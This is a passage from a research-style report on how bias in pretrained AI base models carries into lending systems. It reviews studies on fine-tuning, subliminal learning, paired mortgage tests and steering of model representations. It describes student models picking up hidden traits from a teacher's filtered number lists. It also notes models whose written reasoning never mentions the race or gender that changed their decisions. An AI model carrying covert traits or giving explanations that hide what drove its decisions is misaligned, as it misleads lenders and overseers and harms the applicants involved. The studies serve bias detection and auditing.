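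To study the effect in real networks, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs used to train an image classifier. They then fine-tuned the classifier on other collections without squares and counted how often adding a square to a test photograph turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The square still caused errors, more often when they had retrained only the last layer than when they had retrained every layer. Next, they added squares to fine-tuning photographs at random, so that the square was unrelated to the correct answer. This corrected the bias when they retrained every layer, but only partly when they retrained just the last.

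They found the same persistence with a social bias. They trained a model to tell old faces from young ones, using photographs in which most men were old and most women were young. They then retrained its last layer on equal numbers of old and young men and women. The model still tended to classify men as old.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. They agreed that image models inherit bias but found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct it, often with almost no loss of performance.

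*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), by Baksi, Singh and Joshi, repeated Steed's two tasks on a similar model called BERT. The three work on Wells Fargo's model risk staff but wrote in a personal capacity. They confirmed that balancing the numbers of men's and women's biographies did not help. They then found the 75 words closest to "he" and "she" in BERT's internal representations and deleted those words from the biographies, which reduced the bias in every occupation. This resembles a bank's usual search for proxies, applied to words instead of columns. But the paper's title claims too much, because in the toxicity task, deleting the identity terms again worked only on a model without pretraining.

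### Image models and prompts in 2025

CLIP models match images with captions, and developers use them as the image-reading part of larger systems. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, took ten CLIP models of similar accuracy but different levels of bias and connected each to the same language model. They kept the training data and settings identical, so the resulting systems differed mainly in their CLIP model. They tested whether systems with more biased CLIP models showed more bias when answering questions about images and writing captions.

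None of the 28 combinations of bias measure, task and characteristic showed a reliable relationship. The strongest rank correlation, a measure that compares only the order of the models, was 0.61 (p = 0.06). With ten models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to pass the usual significance test, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

Ramos and colleagues explain the result by convergence between the CLIP models' representations, whose average similarity rose from 0.940 to 0.994 across the ten models. They had frozen both the CLIP model and the language model and trained only a small connector between them, which learned to translate each CLIP model's output into a form the language model could use. The choice of CLIP model therefore matters less, but the finished systems could still be unfair. All ten systems contained the same language model, and a correlation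 across CLIP models cannot detect a bias that every system got from that language model.

Apple researchers found nearly the opposite for prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave four language models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun meant. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male. They measured this first by letting the model continue the text, then by giving it a task prompt, sometimes with worked examples. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. None of the debiasing prompts they tried worked consistently across models, tasks and groups.

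### Why the results differ

Prompting changes none of the model's weights, retraining the last layer changes a few, and full fine-tuning can change all of them, so each method has more opportunity than the last to overwrite a bias. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), a study of language models on tabular data, is consistent with this, as fine-tuning was significantly fairer than putting examples in the prompt in 72.2% of comparisons. But the pattern does not always hold. When Jin and colleagues froze their repaired model and trained only a new final layer, bias on the test sentences fell in one pair of datasets and rose in another.

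More retraining also helps only if the new data contradict the bias. Steed's pretrained classifier still reacted to "gay" after the word was deleted from the training data, because no remaining example showed it in a harmless comment. A lender's own data may likewise lack examples that contradict a bias about groups it has rarely served. The data may also reinforce a bias if the lender's past decisions were discriminatory.

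Finally, many of the earlier studies used one measure of bias before adaptation and a different one after it, such as the sentiment of the words a model associates with a group and then the false-alarm rate of a toxicity classifier. Two different measures may not correlate even if the bias persists. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure both times, which is one reason their correlations are so high.

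But the correlation can be high even when the size of the bias changes. It would still be perfect if every occupation's gap halved. In sentences where the grammar makes clear whom the pronoun refers to, a prompt with worked examples cut the average gap of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, from 27.7% to 5.6%. In ambiguous sentences, the gap barely changed, from 46.0% to 45.9%. If the same is true of lending documents, an inherited bias will do the most damage in files where the evidence is thin or unclear.

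### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A lender may also adapt a base model through distillation, which means training a second model (the student) on the base model's outputs. The student may copy the base model's biased answers. In one comparison in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), a student trained on a reasoning model's outputs gave stereotyped responses 10.5% of the time, against 4.9% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

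In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a trait from training data unrelated to that trait, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researcher instructs a teacher model to love cats, for example, and has it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removes everything except correctly formatted numbers. A student fine-tuned on 10,000 of these lists may then name the cat as its favourite animal far more often than before.

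Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is fine-tuned. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses less computation than full fine-tuning because it leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a correction of rank 8 has about 65,500 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. In one experiment, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before fine-tuning and in 50.4% after fine-tuning at rank 32, but in only 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also nearly disappeared at rank 32 when the researchers removed the standing instructions (the system prompt) that had accompanied every training example, with the rate falling to 12.9%.

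Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that full fine-tuning typically prevents the effect. But they produced it without LoRA by penalising large changes to the model, so LoRA is not the only cause.

Researchers disagree about whether teacher and student must share a base model for subliminal learning to occur. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), it occurs mainly when the two start from the same weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang and Anand (2026) found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. Even if the effect is common, it may not be strong. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method worked in only one of four models and failed to transmit a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans.

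None of these experiments measured a gap in loan approvals, which is very different from a preference for wolves. But they suggest that reading through the training data for offensive content may not be enough for a lender to rule out an inherited trait, and that a test may miss such a trait if it doesn't use the exact system prompt used in production.

### Which stage of training, and which kind of model

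A lender inherits any fault in the model it buys, but the supplier may have introduced that fault after pretraining, while training the model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models favoured female and Black job applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities. These effects were much weaker in the same kind of model before instruction tuning.

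Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, followed one open model, Olmo-3-7B, through each stage of its training. They asked it 4,442 questions with many acceptable answers, such as to name a random popular butterfly, and looked for answers it gave more than 65% of the time. They called a preference for one answer deep if it generally survived when they put the question in other everyday settings, and shallow if it did not. Deep preferences affected 9.8% of questions after pretraining and 12.6% after all training, while shallow ones rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Further fine-tuning intended to vary the answers reduced shallow preferences by 10.3 percentage points but deep ones by only 4.5. If social biases behave like these preferences, which nobody has shown, lenders will have the most trouble removing those that date from pretraining.

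Adaptation can add bias too. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) tested language models on loan approvals and found that putting eight example cases in the prompt could create a sizeable gap between groups in how often creditworthy applicants were approved. The one model fine-tuned for finance had the largest such gap on data from Ghana.

Lenders mostly work with tabular data, and there is much less evidence about base models built for it. TabPFN, the best-known, is pretrained on a huge number of artificial datasets and then uses labelled rows supplied by the user to make predictions for a new table. Because its pretraining data are artificial, it has no web stereotypes to pass on, but the user's rows may still reflect past discrimination. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, judged its pretraining "helpful but insufficient" for fairness. *Training Fair Tabular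 Foundation Models* (2026) proposes building equal treatment of groups into the pretraining. A review of such models for lending, *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), still lists fairness as a direction for future research. There seem to be no bias-transfer experiments on models pretrained on bank transactions.

### Why a bias score for the base model is not enough

The experiments give lenders little reason to rely on a bias score that a supplier might publish for its model. Salman and colleagues found that putting the yellow square on more photographs made the original classifier more sensitive to it, but did not consistently do the same to the fine-tuned one. A score can also depend on which data the tester chose. Among 29 CLIP models that Ramos and colleagues compared, the one with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures containing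 guitars.

The score is more informative if the lender only prompts the model and the supplier tested it on a very similar task. Even then, the lender needs a use-level test to measure the gap among its own applicants, and a further comparison to find its source.

### Replacing the base model

A lender can make that comparison by swapping in a rival base model and holding everything else fixed. If it fine-tunes the model, it can also swap the training data, to measure how much each contributes to the gap between groups. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped both in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data. They repeated the fine-tuning three times with different random starting points and tested the results for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival"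 to one with "10% mortality". Models that shared pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only fine-tuning data. Most of these biases are errors of reasoning rather than gaps between groups, but the same design would work for lending.

Suppose the invented lender with the 15-point approval gap had fine-tuned a language model on its past loans. It now repeats the work with a rival base model and with another lender's loans, and averages several training runs for each combination:

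| Approval gap, in percentage points | Own past loans | Another lender's loans |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 15 | 10 |
| Rival base model | 11 | 6 |

Changing the base model narrows the gap by 4 points whichever loans the lender uses, and changing the loans narrows it by 5, so both contribute to the gap. The remaining 6 points may reflect real differences in risk or a flaw that both base models share. If the bottom-right figure were 10 instead of 6, the original base model would widen the gap only when combined with the lender's own loans, and it would be wrong to blame either alone.

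Repeated runs are needed because fine-tuning involves chance. If retraining the same system gives gaps from 12 to 18 points, a 4-point difference between two single runs could easily be due to chance. The lender should also set each cut-off so that total approvals stay at 1,050. Otherwise, a rival model that scored everyone lower would change the AIR even if it treated the groups alike.

Keeping the adaptation fixed while changing the base model is difficult. A small model trained on one base model's outputs usually won't work with another's, so the lender has to retrain it using the same procedure. A prompt that staff refined for months on one base model may work poorly on the other. The lender could also run the comparison with a plain prompt to see whether the result depends on the wording.

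A lender that only prompts the base model can do all this without seeing inside it. It needs the original documents, the exact prompts, its applicants' estimated race and other group data, and permission to send the files to a second supplier. It also needs the supplier to keep the old version of the model available, because a comparison with an updated version would test something different. Fine-tuning through a supplier's own service is a bigger obstacle. Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so a lender could not be sure of repeating the procedure elsewhere. With downloadable weights, the lender could control the procedure itself.

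Finding out when the base model acquired the flaw requires even more access. Vo and colleagues could do this for Olmo-3 because its developer had released a copy from each stage of training, along with the instruction data, but they could trace only a small fraction of its preferences to a particular training example. For two closed models, Anthropic's Sonnet-5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they measured only how strong the preferences were, not where they came from.

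## Mortgage applications given to language models: what paired tests found

A lender can trace a flaw more easily if it adapts a base model only by writing a prompt. Because the lender supplied no training data, the flaw cannot come from its past loans. If the model treats two applications differently when only the applicant's race differs, and nothing in the prompt causes this, the model must have learned to do so before the lender got it. Lenders do not normally let language models decide on mortgages, but a use-level test is most likely to find an inherited flaw and show where it came from when the model is adapted this way.

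### From résumés to loan files

The paired design comes from a hiring study that the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published in 2004. They sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago, randomly giving each résumé a name typical of white or Black Americans. The résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks. Researchers now run similar tests on language models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, built 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings, taking some of the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's lists.

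An employer who received one résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to send different résumés and compare averages. A language model keeps no memory between separate requests, so a tester can submit the same file twice. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, treat the model as a function G of the trait the tester changes, t, and everything else in the file, z. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the effect of changing the trait from t to t′ for that applicant is simply

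G(t′, z) − G(t, z)

They met this condition by running downloadable models on local hardware with the randomness turned off. Suppliers of closed models do not guarantee identical answers to identical requests, so anyone testing those models has to average the results over many pairs.

The tester must also keep z the same. This is easy when race is one line in a form and harder in free text. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a language model writes both versions of a loan application and is told to make only minimal edits. Rewriting can still alter facts. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) asked language models to rewrite consumer complaints in different styles while preserving every fact. Two other models then checked a sample of the rewrites. One flagged changes that could affect the outcome in 3.3% of them, and the other in 11.7%.

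### The mortgage experiment

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, applied the design to mortgages. The August 2025 version of their paper uses 1,000 real applications from 2022, drawn from records that lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The prompt listed the loan amount, property value, income, state, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). It asked the model whether to approve the loan and which of 15 interest rates to offer. The public records omit credit scores, so the researchers assigned each application scores of 640, 715 and 790 in turn, and labelled the applicant once as Black and once as white at each score. This gave 6,000 applications, which they analysed with the regression

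y = β₁ · CreditScore + β₂ · Black + φ + u

where y is the approval decision or the interest rate, φ is a separate constant for each loan and u is the error. The constant absorbs everything about the loan that stays the same, so β₂ is the average difference between the two versions of an application.

The main model, GPT-4 Turbo, approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often and quoted them rates 35 basis points higher (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). The gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, they were 13.3 percentage points and 47 basis points, and the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over the life of an average loan.

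Bowen and colleagues also express the gaps in credit-score points, by dividing the effect of race by the effect of one point of credit score. Being labelled Black was equivalent to losing 120 points for approvals and about 30 for interest rates. The approval figure is the less reliable of the two. It is large partly because credit scores had little effect on this model's approvals. A 61-point rise increased the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points on average, and by only 1.9 for white applicants. Using the effect for white applicants would raise the approval equivalent to about 270 points, although the scores in the experiment spanned only 150. The interest-rate equivalent would rise only to 34.

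GPT-4 Turbo approved 96% of the applications labelled white and 87% of the same applications labelled Black, an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.91. That would pass both the 0.80 rule of thumb and the stricter 0.90 threshold that Relman Colfax used for Upstart. A lender that calculated only this ratio would have had no reason to investigate, even though the race label caused the entire gap. Testing only for sex differences would also have missed the racial gap, because the model showed no significant difference between men and women. The model also quoted 70-year-olds rates 17 basis points higher than 30-year-olds.

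The researchers gave the same applications to seven other models, all of which their suppliers have since replaced with newer ones:

| Model | Approval gap for Black applicants (percentage points) | Interest-rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1.1 | +19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | −9.8 | +23.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | none (approved everyone) | +6.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.3 (not significant) | +23.7 |
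| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 version | −31.9 | +47.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2024 version | −8.3 | +36.5 |
| GPT-4 | +0.3 (not significant) | +9.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −8.5 | +35.2 |

The average gap was equivalent to about 52 credit-score points for approvals and 22 for interest rates. All eight models quoted Black applicants higher rates. A lender that tested only approvals would have cleared GPT-4 and both Llama models.

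Claude 3 Opus also answered nearly all the applications labelled white but only 74% of those labelled Black, even after up to ten attempts. When it gave a reason for refusing, the reason was often that the application included race. The AIR was 0.88 among the applications it answered, but would be 0.66 if a lender treated the unanswered ones as denials. A tester who excludes refusals as technical failures would therefore miss much of the harm.

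Lenders would not normally tell a model the applicant's race, so the researchers also replaced the label with names that more than 80% of survey respondents had perceived as Black or as white. The approval gap shrank to 1.3 points and the interest-rate gap to 10 basis points. Naming the city with the largest share of Black residents in a state, instead of the one with the smallest, raised rates by 6 basis points. Effects of this size are easy to miss in a small test. With 6,000 applications, the approval gap for names had a standard error of half a point. With 600, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, which is larger than the gap.

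### Telling the model to use no bias

Bowen and colleagues then added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap disappeared and its interest-rate gap fell from 35 basis points to 14. White applicants' approval rate held steady and their interest rates fell slightly. A lender could add this instruction without access to the model's weights or help from the supplier.

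A more legalistic instruction, to comply with "the Fair Lending Act and ECOA", did less well. It closed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap, partly by treating white applicants worse. Their approvals fell by 4.2 points, while Black applicants' approvals rose by 1.9. Interest rates rose by 18 basis points for white applicants and 7.5 for Black applicants, so a lender that looked only at the gap would see an improvement even though both groups paid more.

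Cook and Kazinnik object that such instructions may mask a bias without removing it. A model can make equal decisions while still encoding race, as in the Bank of England experiment. The lender's immediate concern is whether the instruction still works after someone edits the rest of the prompt, and the lender can test this with the same pairs.

### Results in opposite directions

Cook and Kazinnik tested five downloadable models from 2024, starting with a prompt that gave only a man's race and credit score. At scores below 600, Mistral v0.3 leaned more strongly towards approving Black applicants than white ones, but quoted Black applicants higher interest rates. A lender could therefore conclude that the model favoured Black applicants or white ones, depending on whether it tested only approvals or only interest rates.

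They then repeated the interest-rate test on 197 simulated mortgage applicants, first with the credit score alone and then with income, loan amount and the usual ratios as well. Positive numbers mean higher rates for Black applicants:

| Model | Credit score only (basis points) | Full profile (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +59 | +5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +13 | +32 |
| Mistral v0.3 | +20 | +14 |
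| Command R | −97 | +23 |
| Command R+ | +10 | +16 |

When the models had more financial information, the racial gap shrank in Llama 3.1 8B, as might be expected, but more than doubled in the larger Llama model. In Command R it changed direction, from nearly one percentage point in favour of Black applicants to a quarter of a point against them.

A detail unrelated to the applicant could reverse the result. With the credit-score-only prompt, Mistral's rates were 31 basis points higher for Black applicants when it was told it was a white loan officer, and 37 basis points lower for them when it was told it was a Black loan officer. With the full profile, rates were higher for Black applicants in both cases, by 14 and 7 basis points respectively.

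The layout of the application may also matter. *Accept or Deny?* presented the same loan records to models in several formats, such as labelled fields, a web-page table or a sentence beginning "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". The study compared real groups of men and women instead of matched pairs. One Gemma model became fairer on American data in some formats and less fair in others. However, chance could explain many of the differences between formats, because the test sets contained only about 120 to 290 people. A baseline that guessed at random had a gap between its approval rates for creditworthy men and women of 38 percentage points on the German data and 35 on the American data. No language model had a gap above 17 when given labelled fields.

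The sensitivity to race in the paired experiments came from the base models, since the prompts contained no lending history. But what the user wrote affected the size of this sensitivity and sometimes its direction. A supplier's bias score is therefore of limited use, even to a lender that only writes prompts, unless the supplier tested a very similar prompt.

### Separating bias from instability

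A language model may change its answer for trivial reasons, so some pairs will receive different decisions even if race has no effect. Suppose the invented lender submits 1,000 pairs with white-sounding and Black-sounding names. In 60 pairs the model approves only the white-named applicant, and in 40 only the Black-named one. The gap is 2 percentage points, but the decision changed in 100 pairs. If the names had no systematic effect, those 100 pairs would split roughly evenly, and the test statistic is

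(60 − 40) / √(60 + 40) = 2

which is just large enough to count as significant by the usual standard. The lender should also submit each file twice with the same name. If the decision then changes in 80 pairs, most of the 100 changes reflect general instability, which is a fault in a credit system but a different one from racial bias.

Priest measured both problems in the complaint experiment. Complaints written in styles associated with older, better-educated or richer people got slightly more generous outcomes, but how often the complainant got money differed by no more than half a percentage point. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. To find out why, Priest scored identical texts repeatedly, changed the order of the possible answers and compared independent rewrites in the same style. In the one model where this analysis was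 possible, consistent effects of style accounted for about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint.

Priest also changed facts that should matter, such as adding a documented bank error, and found that these changes had at least 49 times as much effect as style. Credit models need the same check. Llama 3 8B approved every mortgage application, so it would pass any paired test of approvals even though it would be useless to a lender. Changing the credit score as well as the name would reveal that the model approves everyone.

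### When to repeat the test

A paired test result applies only to the model version, prompt and format tested, so a lender should repeat the test when any of these changes. Upgrading to a newer model from the same supplier can narrow or widen the approval gap. The gap fell from 32 percentage points to 8 between two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but rose from zero to 8.5 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo.

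Retesting only after a visible change to the model may not be enough. When Bowen and colleagues repeated their main experiment after three months, again using the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap had grown from 8.5 points to 13.5 and its interest-rate gap from 35 basis points to 44. The approval gap changed by more than six standard errors, so chance or the choice of applications is unlikely to explain it. The supplier may have made an unannounced change, but outsiders cannot tell. A lender that stores its test pairs can rerun them on a schedule, though pairs built from last year's files will not cover new kinds of applicants who first appear this year.

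### Disparities carried by other variables

A paired test keeps income, debt and credit score the same, so it cannot detect a disparity caused by differences in those factors. Bowen and colleagues showed this with a separate sample of 1,000 approved loans for which they had real credit scores. Without any mention of race, GPT-4 Turbo recommended rates 30 basis points higher for Black borrowers than for white ones. After the researchers controlled for credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio, the gap shrank to 5.5 basis points and was no longer significant. Before any such adjustment, the actual lenders had charged Black borrowers 15 basis points more on the same loans.

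A model that never receives race or a sign of it will show no gap in a paired test, whatever its effect on real applicants. The same is true of conventional systems. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, by Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, reports that race-blind government underwriting software approves minority applicants less often than white applicants, and that observable risk factors explain most of the racial gap in lenders' denials.

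Such a gap may be lawful if the variables predict repayment and no less discriminatory alternative exists. But the lender did not choose how heavily the model penalises a low credit score, because that weight came from the base model's training. If the weight is too high, it is an inherited flaw that a paired test cannot detect. An AIR or a comparison of average prices among real applicants can reveal the gap, and repayment data can help show whether the weight is justified.

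Repayment data are only informative in large samples, however. When the prompt disclosed the borrowers' real race, GPT-4 Turbo's rates were 43 basis points higher for Black borrowers, even after adjusting for risk. Bowen and colleagues argue that this was probably unprofitable as well as unfair, because Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. They estimated the difference at 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 4.2. That error is large when only about a tenth of all the borrowers fell behind, so the true difference could be large in either direction. The legal objection to pricing by race does not depend on repayment rates.

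### Errors in reading the documents

These mortgage experiments gave the model a finished list of facts. In practice, a base model is more likely to help produce that list, and its errors at that step may concern someone other than the applicant. The foreign-deposit test by Toles and colleagues examined this earlier step using paired deposits that differed only in the sender's name. It used models from 2026, so sensitivity to names persisted after the 2024 models.

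GPT-5.5 never flagged deposits from people with English, Spanish or French names, but flagged 70% of those from people whose names were in Arabic, Hindi or Chinese script. When the researchers wrote the same names in the Latin alphabet, it flagged none, so the script triggered the flags. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped flagging Arabic and Hindi names after the same change but still flagged 70% of the Chinese ones. Converting names to the Latin alphabet before the model reads them might therefore be enough for a lender using GPT-5.5, but not for one using Gemini.

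The test used only ten personal names per language, and the question was which deposits "could be" of foreign origin, wording that encourages a broad answer. But a deposit from someone with an English name could also be of foreign origin, and GPT-5.5, Gemini and DeepSeek V4 Pro never flagged those. The models also differed on informal transfer networks such as *hawala*, which many migrant workers use to send money. Across six questions unrelated to foreign transactions, Gemini listed payments through these networks 23 percentage points more often than payments through foreign electronic services, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed them 7 points less often.

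A test of the final decision would dilute such an error. Suppose a tenth of one group's files contain a deposit from someone with a non-English name, and the name raises the chance of a foreign flag by 58 percentage points, the average in the experiment. Suppose also that half of the flags lead to a request for more paperwork, and a fifth of the applicants who get one give up. The effect on completed loans is

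0.10 × 0.58 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0058

or about 0.6 percentage points. That is close to the standard error of the name test with 6,000 applications, so a test of final decisions would probably miss it. A test that swaps only the applicant's own name would miss it altogether, because the sender's name stays the same. Asking the model directly about the deposits reveals a gap a hundred times as large, but the lender has to know which step to test and whose name to change.

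## Equal approval rates with race still encoded inside the model

A lender whose language model passes a paired test sees no sign of a problem in the model's decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann found that matched applications got equal approval rates but different internal representations, and they tested whether such a hidden difference matters. They did not write on behalf of the Bank of England, and their paper, dated May 2026, is a preliminary draft. Most of their results concern Google's Gemma-3-12B. Anyone can download its weights, so the researchers could read and alter its representations.

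### The model passes

Tripathy and Buckmann invented 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Each application gave a name, a credit score range, an income, a loan amount, a loan-to-value ratio and a county, and only the name differed within a pair. They blocked every answer except the letters for "approve" and "deny". This prevented the model from refusing to answer, which Claude 3 Opus had often done in the earlier mortgage experiment.

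Gemma approved 27.27% of the white-named applications and 27.13% of the Black-named ones, an AIR of 0.995. Its decision differed in only 22 pairs. It approved only the white-named applicant in 12 of them and only the Black-named applicant in the other 10. If names had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur 83% of the time (p = 0.83). Because so few decisions differed, the experiment also rules out a gap of more than about 0.75 percentage points for this prompt and these files. The model's approval rate rose with the credit score, so it was not approving or denying everyone regardless of risk.

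### The difference inside

Tripathy and Buckmann recorded the representation at the end of the prompt in each of Gemma-3-12B's 48 layers, then subtracted the representation for the white-named version of the prompt from the one for the Black-named version. The average difference had a length near zero at the start, about 1,200 in the second-last layer and about 8 in the last. They concluded that the model amplifies a racial signal and then suppresses it before answering.

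The growth is less striking relative to the size of the whole representation. The difference was about 1% of that size at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it grew roughly in proportion to the representation between those layers. The collapse in the last layer may also be partly due to rescaling, since the software library used in the study normally rescales that layer's numbers before returning them. The angle between the two versions, which doesn't depend on scale, was slightly larger in the last layer than before it, meaning the versions were slightly less alike there.

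Some difference is unavoidable, because the model has read two different names. What matters to a lender is whether the difference can affect the decision. To find out, the researchers used activation steering, which means adding chosen numbers to a model's representation at one layer and letting the remaining layers finish the work:

new representation = old representation + α × average difference

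Suppose a representation had only two numbers, averaging (10, 4) for white-named applications and (10.1, 3.9) for Black-named ones. The difference between the averages is (0.1, −0.1). If α is 40, the researcher adds 40 times that difference, or (4, −4), which turns (10, 4) into (14, 0).

Tripathy and Buckmann did this to 32 white-named applications that Gemma had approved, with values of α from 5 to 40. Between layers 18 and 24, the largest push turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Pushes in later layers had little effect. But when they added the difference from layer 46 at layer 24, an α of 10 was enough to reverse every approval. They concluded that the layer 46 difference was relevant to the decision, not just noise.

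Pushing Black-named applications towards white names changed far fewer decisions, and hardly any denials became approvals in either direction. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B also approved both groups at equal rates, but its decisions were easier to reverse for Black-named applications than for white-named ones. A lender therefore can't assume that a result from one model holds for another.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B passed the paired test too, and its representations also diverged, but steering did not reliably reverse its decisions. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model gave the two permitted letters less than half of its total probability, which suggests that steering had made its output incoherent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works poorly when the differences between individual pairs point in inconsistent directions,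 so Llama may still encode race even though steering failed.

### How much the steering proves

Adding the average difference once (α = 1) moves a white-named application to where a Black-named one would be on average. The paired test in effect made the same shift 1,500 times by changing the name, and the decisions hardly changed. The near-complete reversals within a single layer required 40 times the average difference. Steering therefore shows what the racial information could do if something amplified it, but not what it does when a lender uses the model.

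A push that large may also create a state that no application would produce, like the (14, 0) in the example. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common techniques for altering representations often push them outside their natural range. In small constructed networks, they showed that this can activate pathways that ordinary inputs do not, and can even produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. Leaving the natural range is sometimes harmless, but the researcher has to check whether it is.

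Tripathy and Buckmann ran a placebo test using differences between pairs of white names or pairs of Black names. These reversed far fewer approvals, but they were also much shorter, so multiplying them by the same α gave a weaker push. *Genesis Steering* (2026), a study of when models refuse requests, explains that unless researchers set all the pushes to the same length, longer ones look more effective for reasons unrelated to their direction. The layer-46 result has the same problem, because the difference at that layer was longer than the one at layer 24.

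The push towards white names is a better control. It was exactly as long as the push towards Black names but changed far fewer decisions, so length alone does not explain the denials. However, the researchers tested the two pushes on different applications, and the main test used only 32 applications.

They also searched for race with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a representation into thousands of features, each ideally matching one recognisable concept. None of the features that differed between the pairs had an evident connection to race. Ahsan and Wallace (2025) had more success with hospital notes and the older Gemma-2 models in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* They found a feature that responded to "African American" but also to cocaine use and incarceration. When they strengthened it, the models more often predicted that a patient would become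 belligerent, and none of their written explanations mentioned race.

Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that Gemma-3 may spread its representation of race across many features, or that their 16,000-feature autoencoders were too small. Size is unlikely to be the full explanation, since Ahsan and Wallace used autoencoders of the same size. A lender that searched this way and found nothing would have learned little about whether the model encodes race.

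A racial gap appeared in Gemma later, when Tripathy and Buckmann changed the prompt and the weights in ways designed to bring it out.

### Realistic prompts bring out a gap

Ordinary changes to a prompt can have a similar effect. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job candidates, using real résumés and changing only the names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. When the prompts gave little other detail, the models recommended interviewing Black and white candidates at nearly the same rate.

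The researchers then added what an employer might include, such as the company's name and location, text about its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared. Mistral Small 24B's gap grew from 2 points to 11. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. Having the models reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to be highly selective.

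The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's text. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the cause. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the name and pronouns, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

In other hiring studies, the direction of bias was less consistent. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language in a job advert led some models to favour non-white candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalise them. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white candidates by 2.1 points, its 2024 model favoured Black candidates by 0.6, and its 2026 model showed no gap. Newer models may therefore do better than those Karvonen and Marks tested, but those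 models also showed almost no gap until the prompt became realistic. For this reason, the prompt in a paired test should include the lender's credit policy and any target approval rate.

Karvonen and Marks found all these gaps from the models' answers alone. One of their models was Gemma-3-12B, which Tripathy and Buckmann steered in the mortgage experiment. Pushing its representations towards Black names caused mortgage denials, yet it favoured Black candidates when given realistic hiring prompts. The results do not contradict each other, because the tasks differ, but the mortgage steering result would have been a poor guide to the direction of the bias in hiring.

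Karvonen and Marks tried to use the models' internal features to predict which models would become biased. They saw a suggestive correlation but had too few models to rely on it. They also tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, but their results were inconsistent.

### Correcting the representation

Access to the weights was more useful for repair. Karvonen and Marks averaged a model's representations over texts about Black people and texts about white people, then took the direction from one average to the other. They did the same for gender. While the model was running, they set every representation's position along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

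v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

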